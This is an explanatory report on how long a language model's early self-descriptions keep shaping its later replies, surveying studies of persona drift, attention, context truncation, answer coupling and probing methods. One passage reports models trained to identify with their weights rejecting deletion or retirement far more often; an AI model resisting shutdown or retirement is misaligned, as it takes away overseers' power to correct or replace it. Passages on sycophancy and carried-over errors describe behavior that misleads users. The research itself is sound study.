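# How Long a Language Model's Early Self-Descriptions Influence Its Behavior

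## What an early self-description is and what can happen to it

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for each possible next piece of text based on everything written so far. Software then picks one, and the cycle repeats. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and in conversation they often describe themselves, for example as cautious or as having no preferences. In this report, a *self-statement* is a sentence in the model's own turn that describes its identity, traits, preferences or intended conduct.

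Suppose a user asks an assistant for help with a trip to France, and its first reply includes the sentence "I always tell people when I'm unsure." Much later, at turn 50, the assistant has to give the opening hours of a small museum in Lyon, which it does not reliably know. Does the early sentence still make any difference to the answer? (A turn is one message by one speaker and a round is one message from each, so turn 50 closes round 25. Studies use both units.)

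### Why a model rereads its own words

Models handle text as *tokens*, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Chat software groups the tokens into messages, each with a role. The system message usually comes first and holds the developer's instructions. User turns then alternate with assistant turns, which hold the model's replies. All of this has to fit into the *context window*. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines the window as all the text a model can reference when generating a response, including the response itself, and gives sizes of up to a million tokens.

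Between replies, the model keeps no private record of the conversation. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the company's developer interface as stateless, so the developer's program sends the whole history again with each request. OpenAI likewise describes each text generation request as independent and stateless. Both companies can also store the transcript, but the model still receives the old turns as input. The sentence from the first reply can therefore influence turn 50 only if it, or later text that it shaped, is still in the transcript. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the context to a short-term memory that holds each turn word for word and that the model rereads at every step.

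*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a guessing game in which a user tells a model to choose a number secretly and reply only "DONE". Several turns later the user asks for the number and the model answers 7. That answer does not establish that the model had settled on 7 earlier, since the transcript contained only "DONE". If a model instead writes "I always tell people when I'm unsure", the transcript does contain the statement, but this does not prove that the model had such a policy when it wrote it.

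The rereading happens through *attention*. The model holds a list of numbers, a vector $h_j$, for each token $j$ so far. To choose what follows the latest token $t$, each of many attention heads compares a *query* made from token $t$ with a *key* made from every token up to and including $t$. It then mixes together the *values* made from those tokens. In the notation of Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, slightly simplified:

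$$s_{t,j}=\frac{(W_k h_j)\cdot(W_q h_t)}{\sqrt d},\qquad \alpha_{t,j}=\frac{e^{s_{t,j}}}{\sum_{i=1}^{t}e^{s_{t,i}}},\qquad \text{output}_t=\sum_{j=1}^{t}\alpha_{t,j}\,W_v h_j$$

The matrices $W_q$, $W_k$ and $W_v$ come from training and stay fixed during the conversation, and $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The middle formula is the *softmax*, which turns any set of scores into positive weights that sum to 1.

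Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attention head reads three tokens, which are "unsure" from the first reply, "Lyon" from the user's question, and "is", the latest token of the answer. Let $d=4$, and let the query of "is" have dot products of 4, 2 and 0 with the three keys. Dividing by $\sqrt 4=2$ gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which total 11.11, so the weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Suppose also that one coordinate of the values makes hedging words such as "probably" more likely, and that it is 1.0 for "unsure", 0.2 for "Lyon" and 0 for "is". The head's output in that coordinate is 0.665 × 1.0 + 0.245 × 0.2 + 0.090 × 0 = 0.714, and nearly all of it comes from the old self-statement.

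The model adds these attention outputs to the vector of the latest token, head by head and layer by layer, and computes the next token's probabilities from the final result. A self-statement therefore shifts those probabilities, as does every other token in the window, but doesn't fix the output as a rule in a program would. Because the attention weights must sum to 1, each new token takes some weight from the earlier ones. A later section tests this *dilution* as a cause of fading.

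### The trained default

The other big influence on turn 50 is the model's training. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages. First, the model learns to predict the next token on a very large body of text, so it can continue the lines of almost any character. Then, in post-training, developers teach it to play one particular character, a helpful AI assistant. They may fine-tune it on curated conversations, reward it for the kinds of replies that people rated highly, and train it against a written specification. All this changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that include the matrices above. The *trained default* is how the model behaves when nothing in the context describes the model.

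Lu and colleagues had each of three open models answer 240 questions with no system message, and again with bland ones such as "Respond as yourself", to capture its default character. They concluded that post-training steers a model toward this character but "only loosely tethers" it there.

Developers can also train a self-description into the weights. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports on models that learned to identify with different things. Those that learned to identify with their weights, through sentences such as "I am my parameters, and I end when that tensor no longer exists", rejected the deletion of their parameters 45 percentage points more often than the base model did, although the training data showed no such refusals. This kind of self-conception is part of the trained default, so it does not become more distant as a conversation grows, as a self-description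 in the conversation would.

Across nine evaluations, *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' descriptions of their own behavior are mostly descriptions of AI assistants in general. The running example, "I always tell people when I'm unsure," sounds like one of these. If the model would have flagged its doubts by default, a flagged doubt at turn 50 is no evidence that the sentence was still influencing the model, or that it ever had. An experimenter needs to run the same conversation without the sentence for comparison, and would do better with a self-description that differs from the model's default behavior.

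### Who wrote the early text

The same content can enter a conversation in three ways. A developer can write it in the system message ("You always tell people when you are unsure"), which makes it an *assigned persona*. A user can write it in a user turn, as a description of the assistant or a request to it. Or the model can write it about itself. Most research on persistence concerns the first two, and there are several reasons to doubt that the results carry over to the third.

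Many models represent assistant, user and system messages differently. Li, Li and colleagues placed identical texts in each type of message, changing only the role marking. In 13 of 25 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), the internal representations distinguished the assistant version from the other two. When asked who wrote the message, Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" with probability 0.77 for the assistant version and at most 0.07 for the others. The other 12 models showed no such distinction, so applying results about user text to assistant text looks less risky for them. However, these findings concern how a model handles a message it has just read, and provide little evidence about how it treats an early message at turn 50.

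Even the two outside sources, the system message and the user turn, can affect a model differently. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) moved an identical block of researcher-written rules from the system message to the user turn. Compliance rose by 6.6 points in Claude Haiku, fell by 8.7 in Gemini Flash and did not clearly change in Sonnet 5. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) tested conflicting instructions, also written by researchers. OpenAI's gpt-oss models followed an operator's line about 88% of the time when it came last as a real developer message, but only 54% to 63% of the time when it was in a user message with a text label.

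Telling a model that it wrote an argument can affect its behavior even if it didn't write it. *Who Flips?* (2026) showed seven models a counterargument to their answers, either anonymously or with a clause stating that the model had written it in an earlier session. Adding the clause made every model change its answer more often, by 7.1 points on average.

The closest evidence on a model's own turn comes from Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, who put a "Yes" or "No" into the model's previous turn and measured how far it shifted the answer to a second question about the same thing (*Is chess a sport?*, then *Is chess physically demanding?*). This shift is the *coupling* between the answers. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the first answer pulled the second in its own direction for 12% of question pairs when the system message described an opinion survey, and for 81% under a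 helpful-assistant message. It was the only one of the six models compared in this way whose internal mechanism reversed, but it shows that a developer's text can determine the direction in which a model's own words shift its later answers.

Armstrong wrote those answers, not the model. Anthropic's interface also accepts earlier assistant turns that the model did not generate. So either the model or someone else may have written a given sentence in the assistant's turn. A self-description that the model generated comes from the same weights and context that will produce the later behavior, so the two can agree without either causing the other. Inserting the sentence removes that shared origin, but it sometimes means testing words the model would never have written. A self-description also differs from a persona in that a persona is an instruction, while nothing in the conversation instructs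 the model to act consistently with its own remark.

### Four outcomes at turn 50

The museum in Lyon example has two questions at turn 50, one that calls for the behavior and one about how the assistant described itself. The results are as follows.

| What has happened | Asked for the opening hours | Asked what it said about being unsure |
|---|---|---|
| It still acts on the statement | Flags its doubt, more reliably than the same model does without the sentence | Normally repeats the sentence |
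| It can repeat the statement but does not act on it | States the hours flatly | Repeats the sentence |
| It behaves as if the statement had never been made | Flags doubt exactly as often as the same model does without the sentence | May or may not repeat it |
| It has taken up some other manner | Answers in a way that fits neither the sentence nor the default, such as the user's own breezy certainty | May or may not repeat it |

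The rows overlap somewhat, since a model can repeat its early self-description perfectly and still behave just as it would have without it. All four rows have counterparts in experiments, but the early text in those experiments came from someone other than the model.

In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) had a user state a standing rule, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, and tested whether models still followed it at five points between turns 3 and 12. One of the seven models, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, passed all 125 tests. In a follow-up that excluded the weakest model, compliance at turn 50 was still 90.3%. Explicit rules from a user, at least, can therefore keep influencing a model for many turns.

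When models did break a rule, they could usually still state it. Zhu and Yuan put a recall question to a copy of each failed conversation, and in 70 of 79 cases the model could restate the rule it had just broken. Gemini-3.1-Pro accounts for 47 of the failures, but the proportion is similar without it (27 of 32). *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) likewise found that models restated their constraints with 97.3% accuracy while continuing to violate them. Zhu and Yuan use "declarative fade" for the reverse case, in which a model follows a rule it can no longer state.

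The best example of the third outcome comes from personas that researchers assigned in the system message. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt, in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. On a personality questionnaire, the models' scores moved away from their characters and toward those of the same models with no persona. This comparison justifies the phrase "as if it had never been made", because a weakening persona alone would not show that a model was returning to its default behavior.

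A model may begin to take on the other speaker's role during a conversation. In an early measurement of instruction drift, Li, Liu and colleagues had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different system messages that the researchers had written. Within eight rounds, the copy under test followed its own instruction less and had begun to adopt its partner's. Lu and colleagues found that models also drifted from their default character when they had no system message. Conversations about coding or writing kept the models close to that character, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI moved them well away from it. The latest user message predicted where a model stood relative to its default character far better than it predicted how much that had changed since the previous reply.

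Because of that result, we distinguish drift from decay. *Drift* is any change in behavior over a conversation, whatever its cause or direction. *Decay* is a decrease in an early statement's effect on later behavior as the conversation grows. A therapy-like conversation might shift a model's behavior by the same large amount with or without the self-statement, and we could infer nothing about decay from that drift alone.

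### When the sentence has left the context

This report uses "decay" only for a sentence that is still in the window. *Truncation* removes the sentence from the window, which is enough to explain why it no longer has a direct effect, and the user may not notice. Anthropic notes that chat interfaces can manage the window "first in, first out", which would remove the assistant's first reply before almost anything else. OpenAI's *Module*, a reference page for its Ruby code library, lists two settings for a conversation that outgrows the window. The "auto" setting drops items from the beginning, and the default returns an error.

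It is less clear whether a self-description survives compaction. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes this as replacing older turns with a summary that the model writes. The summary might paraphrase "I always tell people when I'm unsure" as "the assistant promised to be candid", or omit it. A paraphrase is new text in a new place, so any influence it has comes from the summary, not the original statement. Reasoning can also be removed. Some of Anthropic's models produce "thinking" text before a reply, and on its older models and all its Haiku models, the interface strips that text from earlier turns. A self-description that appeared only there is gone by the next user message.

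Truncation also affects the three kinds of early text differently. Anthropic's interface keeps the developer's opening instructions in a separate field, outside the list of messages that compaction shortens. An assigned persona can therefore remain word for word while an equally early self-statement disappears. A comparison that ignores this difference would overstate how long the persona's influence lasts relative to the self-statement's.

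Luz de Araujo and colleagues checked whether their dialogues fit within the models' context windows. Each model's longest dialogue was between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens, and the smallest context window was 131,000 tokens, so the personas faded while their full text was still in context.

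## Testing whether a self-description changes behavior at all

A self-description must affect behavior at first for its influence to decay. If it has no initial effect, later probes will measure only noise.

The basic test compares two copies of a conversation that differ only in one sentence of the model's first reply. In one copy, that sentence is the self-description "I always tell people when I'm unsure." In the other, it is a neutral sentence of similar length, such as "I can also suggest places to eat." Both copies then get the same question, and the difference in the answers is the effect of the self-description.

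Suppose, with invented numbers, that an experimenter runs each copy 100 times. The assistant flags doubt about the museum's hours in 62 runs with the sentence and 47 without it, an effect of 15 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.62\times 0.38}{100}+\frac{0.47\times 0.53}{100}}\approx 0.070$$

so the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 29 points. This is barely enough to show that there is an effect, and nowhere near enough to tell whether it has halved by turn 50. With 1,000 runs per copy the margin shrinks to about 4 points either way.

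The choice of replacement text also affects the comparison. Deleting the self-description also shortens the conversation. Replacing it with the opposite claim ("I always give a straight answer") gives a bigger contrast, but the experimenter can't tell which of the two claims affected the model's behavior.

It also helps to test behavior that the statement doesn't mention. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* did this for self-descriptions trained into the weights. Models that learned to identify with their whole model family rejected that family's retirement 27 points more often than the base models did, but rejected the other four kinds of change 17 to 35 points less often. If all the rejection rates had risen, the training might simply have made the models more resistant to change in general.

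### Changing one word in the model's turn

Armstrong ran the most tightly controlled version of the basic test, on 22 open-weight models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. The test covers 120 entities, split evenly among activities, foods, animals and social groups. Each entity has six yes/no questions, and every pair of questions about the same entity appears in both orders. This gives 30 ordered pairs per entity, or 3,600 in total.

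A system message tells the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking an opinion survey. The user asks the first question, Armstrong fills in the model's answer with "Yes" or "No", and the user asks the second question. The two versions of the conversation differ by only one token, so any difference in the second answer must come from that token.

Armstrong measures the second answer in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of Yes divided by the probability of No. The coupling $\kappa$ is the change in these log-odds when the first answer $a$ switches from No to Yes:

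$$\ell_a=\ln\frac{p(\text{Yes}\mid a)}{p(\text{No}\mid a)},\qquad \kappa=\ell_{\text{Yes}}-\ell_{\text{No}}$$

In another example with invented numbers, the model is asked *Is chess a sport?* and then *Is chess physically demanding?* After an earlier Yes, it says Yes to the second question with probability 0.80, so the log-odds are ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39. After an earlier No, the probability is 0.60 and the log-odds are ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41. The coupling is the difference, 0.98, and its positive sign means that the first answer made the same answer to the second question more likely.

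The same coupling can have almost no visible effect when the model is nearly certain. A shift of 0.98 in log-odds lowers a probability of 0.99 only to about 0.97, and the model still says Yes practically every time. Models were often this certain. In about two thirds of the test pairs for the 19 instruction-tuned models, the model gave its preferred answer to the second question a probability of at least 0.99 when that question was asked alone. In raw probability, the first answer moved the second by 6 to 22 percentage points on average in 21 of the models. The exception was the tiny Qwen3-0.6B, at 71 points.

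One word in the model's own turn measurably affects its next answer. However, $\kappa$ compares Yes only with No, not with a baseline with no earlier answer, so it can't show whether Yes raised the second answer or No lowered it.

Armstrong also looked for the effect inside the models. The difference between the answer token's vectors in the Yes and No conversations gives a "commitment direction" for the first question. When two questions had similar directions, their coupling tended to be more positive. The rank correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 across models, measured on entities not used to choose the layer.

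Averaging these directions over many questions gives one shared direction $g$ per model. To test whether the coupling depends on it, Armstrong removed it from the model's vectors while the model was running:

$$h\leftarrow h-\big((h\cdot g)-m\big)\,g$$

*Ablation* replaces the part of each vector $h$ that lies along $g$ with a constant $m$, the average for ordinary text, and leaves the rest of $h$ unchanged. Ablating $g$ across a band of layers left at most 17% of the coupling in any model. Ablating a random direction instead left between 75% and 106% in the instruction-tuned models.

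That is strong evidence that the coupling runs through $g$, but weaker evidence that $g$ represents commitment to an earlier answer. Even under a gentler ablation that left the first token alone, Qwen3-1.7B gave the same answer as before to only 60% of questions asked on their own, and Qwen3-4B to 66%. Armstrong concludes that $g$ carries part of the general disposition to say yes or no. There may be no comparable direction for "I am cautious", which is not an answer to a yes/no question.

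### An earlier Yes can produce a No

In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, an earlier answer pushed later ones away from itself for more than half of the pairs. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, only 19% of the pairs had positive coupling, meaning that the earlier answer pulled later ones toward itself.

Some of the negative coupling is reasonable, because a model that has called a tomato a fruit has a reason not to call it a vegetable, and both questions are in the set. But the base models, which have had no post-training, had mostly positive coupling on the same questions. Armstrong therefore tested how the model uses its first answer when answering the second question, by adding a fixed step along $g$ and counting the questions for which the step moved the answer in the opposite direction.

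| Model | Pairs with positive coupling | Questions that moved the opposite way |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 93% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 48% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 63% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 44% | 43% |
| Qwen3-4B, base | 74% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B, instruction-tuned | 52% | 14% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, later release from the same base | 12% | 96% |

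Tuning changed what the model did with its earlier answer for all three base models, though three is a small sample. The two releases built on the Qwen3-4B base also differ greatly, so a result for one release may not hold for the next.

Anyone measuring persistence needs to track the sign of each coupling. Positive and negative couplings cancel in an average, so a model with strong effects in both directions can appear to have none. A coupling that goes from −1.0 to −0.3 over time has weakened, even though the number has risen. If self-descriptions behave like these answers, "I always tell people when I'm unsure" could make some models flag *fewer* doubts in the next reply, perhaps because they have already covered the point.

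The system message can also change the sign of the effect, as it did in the earlier example of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, where positive pairs rose from 12% to 81%. When the helpful-assistant prompt replaced the survey prompt in that model, the ten attention heads that had accounted for all of the coupling had the opposite effect. The same change raised the share of positive pairs from 44% to 62% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 19% to 33% in Llama-3.1-8B, while the other three models that Armstrong compared moved by about 3 points or less. A starting effect measured under one system message is therefore not a reliable baseline for a decay curve measured under another.

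Armstrong's study measures the initial size of the effect but not how long it lasts, because the second question always comes immediately after the first answer. It also uses one-word answers about chess and tomatoes, not descriptions of the model. Armstrong inserted both answers for every question, and the models were so certain that one of the two was often an answer they would almost never have given.

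*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) suggests that it could matter whether the model produced the self-description itself. It varied the answer in the model's turn and tested whether the model kept it. Swapping in a second sample of the model's usual answer changed almost nothing. When the turn contained one of the model's own rare answers, a follow-up line worded as fairly confident raised the rate of switching back to the usual answer by 32.5 to 76.8 points in nine of ten models, and the content of the line made little difference. The experiment concerned repeated answers to one question, not coupling between answers to two, so it can't be used to correct Armstrong's numbers. But it is a good reason to test a model's own self-descriptions separately from those an experimenter wrote for it.

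### The model's own answer and somebody else's

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change...*, used answers that the model had actually given. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. A second prompt then either displayed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx", and invited the model to give a final answer. The prompt also contained advice from another model, which agreed, disagreed or was itself blanked out. (No such adviser existed. The researchers invented its answers and its stated accuracy.)

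Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see that answer and in 32.5% when it couldn't. When the advice was blanked out, it never changed a visible answer. When the advice contradicted its answer, it switched 39.2% of the time if the answer was visible and 85.0% if it wasn't.

A model's statement and its later behavior can agree because both come from the same weights. This design addresses that problem by keeping the first answer, and whatever inclined the model toward it, the same in both conditions. The conditions differ only in whether the model can see that answer and in a line of the prompt telling the model which condition it is in.

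Three other models showed the same pattern. Making the answer visible reduced how often the model changed it by 16.7 percentage points in Gemma 3 27B, 15.3 in GPT-4o and 24.5 in o1-preview. A fifth model, DeepSeek 7B, did not follow the advice, and the researchers ended their analysis of it early.

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma was just copying the visible text by giving it a task it could do perfectly, deciding which of two numbers was even. When they replaced the model's own answer with a wrong one, Gemma changed it 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own correct answers. So Gemma was still using the question, although it kept about a quarter of the wrong answers.

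The researchers then told Gemma, in a sentence in the user's turn, that the first answer came from a different model of similar size. This was enough to remove the effect. The answer changed in 33.2% of cases when the first answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. The researchers take this as evidence of a drive for self-consistency. They may be right, but the prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which gave Gemma a new reason to discount the answer.

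In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas with answers on a seven-point scale. For each dilemma, they picked a position that the model had not preferred and described it in the prompt as the previous answer of the model, the user or another AI. They counted the model as committed if it then gave that position a higher probability than the one it had originally preferred.

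In three of the models, the attribution made a big difference. GPT-4o committed in 91% of cases when the position was supposedly its own, 44% when it was the user's and 17% when it was another AI's. The figures for DeepSeek-V3.2 were 80%, 61% and 49%, and for Qwen-2.5 they were 100%, 100% and 61%. In the other five models, which are mostly newer, the rates for the model's own position and another AI's differed by only 5 to 27 points, and GPT-5.4 had the smallest difference. A separate test of the wording traced the effect to the word "your".

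None of the models had written the position that the prompt attributed to it. *Who Flips?*, as noted earlier, found that models yield more readily to a counterargument labeled as their own. Together, these results suggest that text can count as a model's "own" in these experiments either because it is in the assistant's turn or because someone has told the model that the text is its own. A self-description in a normal conversation is in the assistant's turn, but usually no one has told the model that it is the model's own. The gaps are also smaller in newer models, so it is risky to assume that an effect size from GPT-4o or Gemma 3 applies to other models.

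Wang and Koch also tested whether a planted position survived an argument for the model's original view. It did in 26% to 47% of committed cases in seven models and in 86% in Qwen-2.5. How the researchers had introduced the position made no clear difference in the models with enough committed cases to compare. Because the prompt for this second stage restated the planted position, the test measured resistance to a counterargument and doesn't show whether the position would persist over time.

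### Removing the model's earlier turns

An experimenter can also remove everything the assistant has said, instead of changing one statement. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, using real conversations from two public collections, WildChat and ShareLM. In the main experiments, the earlier assistant turns came from the recorded chats, not from the four models being tested.

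The researchers compared the full history with several shorter versions and used GPT-5 to judge the replies. Replacing each assistant turn with a one-sentence summary often produced replies as good as those from the full history, or better. Keeping only the latest exchange was often enough too. Replacing every assistant turn with a placeholder reduced quality modestly, and deleting the whole history, including the user's turns, reduced it a lot. One reason the shorter versions did well is that 36.4% of the user's messages could be answered without earlier context.

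The judge was asked about the reply's quality and whether it stayed on topic. An assistant that stopped flagging its doubts could score just as well, particularly if the judge didn't know the museum's opening hours either. This result therefore doesn't show that a model's earlier words have little influence.

The same paper gives direct evidence that earlier assistant turns influence later replies. Huang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 look for replies in which GPT-5.2 had wrongly carried something over from those turns, an error they call context pollution. Claude Haiku flagged 104 of 729 replies (14.3%), spread over 59 of 150 conversations. In one example of this error, a user who had received code for one plotting method asked for a different method, and the new code included a setting that belonged to the old one. False facts and stylistic habits carry over in the same way.

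To test whether the length of the history caused the flagged replies, the researchers took the 96 flagged replies in the three most common categories, replaced the earlier assistant turns with unrelated text of equal length, and generated new replies. None was flagged, which rules out length alone as the cause. But this result is less impressive than it looks, because code can't carry over from a history that no longer contains it, and some flags would probably vanish on any second attempt, even with the original history. A fairer control for a self-description would replace only the self-description and leave the rest of the assistant's turns unchanged.

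### Has anyone varied the distance?

As of December 2026, no published study appears to vary the distance between a model's self-description and the test. The closest is *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026), which looked at what models had done in earlier turns rather than how they had described themselves. The researchers ran 20-turn conversations with three open models. Apart from a demonstration at the start, the models wrote their own replies, and the researchers marked each one for refusal, sycophancy (going along with the user) or hallucination (here, any wrong answer).

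On SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model might refuse, a reply was a refusal 90% of the time when the previous reply was a refusal, and 33% of the time when it was not. The 57-point difference is a rough measure of carryover from one turn to the next. For hallucination on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the difference was only 12 points.

These comparisons are between conversations that happened to go one way or the other, not between two edited copies of the same conversation. Simhi and colleagues also put similar questions next to each other, so a model might refuse two in a row simply because both requests were bad. That is less likely to be the whole explanation because, when they held the question fixed, a Llama model's reply still tended to match what it had done the turn before.

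They then looked further back, using

$$\Delta_k=P(\text{refuse}\mid \text{last }k\text{ replies refused})-P(\text{refuse}\mid \text{last }k-1\text{ refused, the one before did not})$$

and the same formula for the other behaviors. $\Delta_1$ is the carryover from the latest reply. $\Delta_2$ compares conversations in which the latest reply was a refusal either way, so it shows what the reply before that adds. Averaged over the models, $\Delta_k$ fell sharply after the first step but was still positive at two and three turns back.

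Even so, an early reply may keep much of its influence after one turn. If a refusal leads to a second refusal, which leads to a third, $\Delta_3$ doesn't count the first refusal's indirect effect on the third. $\Delta_3$ could also be too high, because three refusals in a row may only reflect a conversation full of bad requests.

Two other studies track early material for four turns, but neither involves a model's description of itself. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) compared conversations that stayed shallow with conversations scheduled to include deeper personal disclosure up to turn 7 and then return to shallow talk. Of 38 differences in model behavior at turn 7, 30 were still detectable at turn 11, although they had slowly shrunk. The analysis could not separate the effect of the disclosures from the influence of recent conversation in general. *Lost with a Map* (2026) tracked the values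 in a task by masking their original mention. A later section discusses this method.

Simhi and colleagues also found that the carryover weakened when they shuffled their questions so that each one changed the subject. An experimenter who puts a self-description at the start of a conversation and fills the gap before the test with unrelated questions therefore changes the topic as well as the distance, and could easily confuse their effects.

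## Probing behavior as the conversation grows

To find out how long the statement "I always tell people when I'm unsure" affects a model's behavior, an experimenter has to test the same conversation at several points, such as turns 2, 10, 20 and 50. A *probe* is a fixed test question put to the model at one of these points. If the experimenter asks about the museum's hours at each point and then continues the same conversation, earlier probes can influence the answers to later ones. By turn 50, the transcript would contain three earlier museum questions and their answers, and a model that flagged its doubt at turn 20 might do so again just to match its earlier answer.

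### Copying the conversation

The solution is to copy the conversation at the chosen turn, ask the probe on the copy, save the answer and discard the copy, so that the original conversation continues unaffected. This *fork-and-probe* method is easy to run because each copy is just one more request, containing the same history with the probe added at the end. The experimenter can make 100 copies at turn 20 and get 100 independent answers.

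Asking a model a question can greatly change its internal state. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, generated 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight open models and estimated four emotional states, such as happy versus sad, from the models' internal vectors. Asking a model to rate one of these states from 0 to 9 moved the internal reading a median of 3.1 standard deviations from its value after the user's real next message. A neutral question about the length of the previous reply moved it just as far.

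Copying keeps the probe from affecting the main conversation, but the question can still affect the answer given in the copy. Martorell and Bianchi also kept their questions out of the main conversation, and the models' ratings still matched their internal state after the question much better than their state before it. Asking for the museum's opening hours is therefore safer than asking "Are you a cautious assistant?", which introduces the idea of caution. Comparing answers to the same probe in copies with and without the self-description also helps, because any effect common to both cancels out.

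The internal readings seemed to change most between the first and second turns. A study with probes only at turns 1, 25 and 50 could easily mistake such an abrupt early change for a slow decline. Placing several probes near the start would help avoid this mistake.

### The 2024 benchmark

In 2024, Li and colleagues used this method in the eight-round conversations described earlier, between two copies of a chatbot. They wrote 100 system messages that assigned the copies characters, languages, answer formats, facts to remember or multiple-choice replies. Each message came with a probe and a short program that scored the answer from 0 to 1. For "Always reply in French", the probe was "What do you do in London as a tourist?" and the score was a language detector's confidence that the answer was in French.

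After each conversation ended, the researchers replaced the user's message in each round with the probe and had the chatbot answer again. They averaged the scores over 200 conversations with randomly paired system messages. LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own instruction less and less over the eight rounds. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-16k declined less, by about 10%.

They also tested the chatbot with its partner's probe. For example, if the partner was told to be very happy, they asked the chatbot under test to describe its most disappointing experience, and a program measured how positive the answer was. The chatbot's scores on the partner's instructions rose as the conversation went on. They then gave the partner an empty system message and concluded that the partner's instructions did not cause the main decline. They suspected instead that the chatbot's attention to its own system message fades,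 an explanation tested in a later section.

The benchmark has no version of each conversation without the instruction, so its curves could mix decay with other kinds of drift. This hardly matters for "Always reply in French", since a chatbot would almost never answer an English question in French by default. It matters more for a cheerful character, because the assistant already sounds fairly cheerful by default and the topic of conversation can change how cheerful it sounds.

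### Who plays the user

Using two copies of the same chatbot affects where the conversation goes. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, instructing the models to support or oppose a claim. They converted each reply into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning and style, and subtracted the topic's average embedding. When a model debated itself, its replies moved toward a region where that model's replies typically end up. When it debated a different model, its replies tended to move toward its partner's region. Claude Haiku strongly shifted its partners' replies toward its own region, while GPT-4.1 nano's replies shifted easily toward its partners' regions.

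Ko and Geiping report that every model's "basin separation score" is above 1, but this is weaker evidence for this result than it seems, because the formula can't produce a score below 1. It divides the average squared distance between two models' endpoints by the spread of one model's own endpoints, and the distance already includes that spread. Better evidence is that repeat runs with new random seeds ended in similar regions, and that the models still separated in debates without assigned sides. A persona test in which a model talks to itself may therefore measure that model's usual drift as well as any weakening of the persona.

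The common alternative is to instruct a model to act like a human user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 real people on 165 customer-service tasks. On a 0–100 index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The simulators were too cooperative and too similar to each other, gave their information too early, and rarely pushed back when the assistant made a mistake. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an assistant's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user.

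Neither study measured self-descriptions. But a real user who says "just give me the hours" is asking the assistant to drop its caution. If a simulated user never makes such requests, a self-description like "I always tell people when I'm unsure" could appear to influence the assistant for longer than it would with real users.

The experimenter can avoid simulators by inserting a recorded conversation between the self-description and the probe. Both versions then contain the same later text, so any difference in the answers must come from the one sentence that differs. But the self-description can no longer affect what the assistant writes in between. In a live conversation, it might lead the assistant to flag early doubts that make later ones more likely. Live replies include this effect, but the two versions soon become different conversations, so the experimenter needs many more of them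 to get a clear average. A recording is better for finding out whether the old sentence itself still has an effect, and live replies are better for measuring how much difference it makes in practice.

### What fills the gap

The topic of the intervening turns can matter as much as their number. Lu and colleagues repeated the drift analysis described earlier with a second internal measure of how close a model is to its assistant character. Coding conversations were again stable, and therapy and philosophy conversations again drifted most. Some writing conversations began further from the assistant character and moved back toward it. A probe after 15 turns could therefore show a fall, no change or a recovery, depending on the topic.

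Kruthof (2026) separated the effect of what the user says from the effect of turn count in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, the study in which models could restate their constraints while violating them. A user gave seven models a research brief with hard constraints, then either said "Continue." or pressed for changes, for example with "Make it more novel." Both kinds of conversation had six turns. Adherence to the constraints was about 0.33 points lower under pressure on a 0–4 scale, so at least that part of the decline was due to what the user said rather than the number of turns.

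### Scoring the answers

A program like the French detector gives the same text the same score every time, but it detects only what its author thought of. A list of hedging phrases might catch "I'm not sure" and miss "their website would know better than I do." A judge model can detect doubt in any wording, but standards vary between judges.

Kruthof had two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, score the same proposals. GPT-5.4's adherence scores averaged 0.535 points lower. But the judges agreed closely on how far adherence fell under pressure, differing by at most 0.18 points for any of the seven models. Subtracting one condition's scores from another's cancels any constant difference in strictness between judges.

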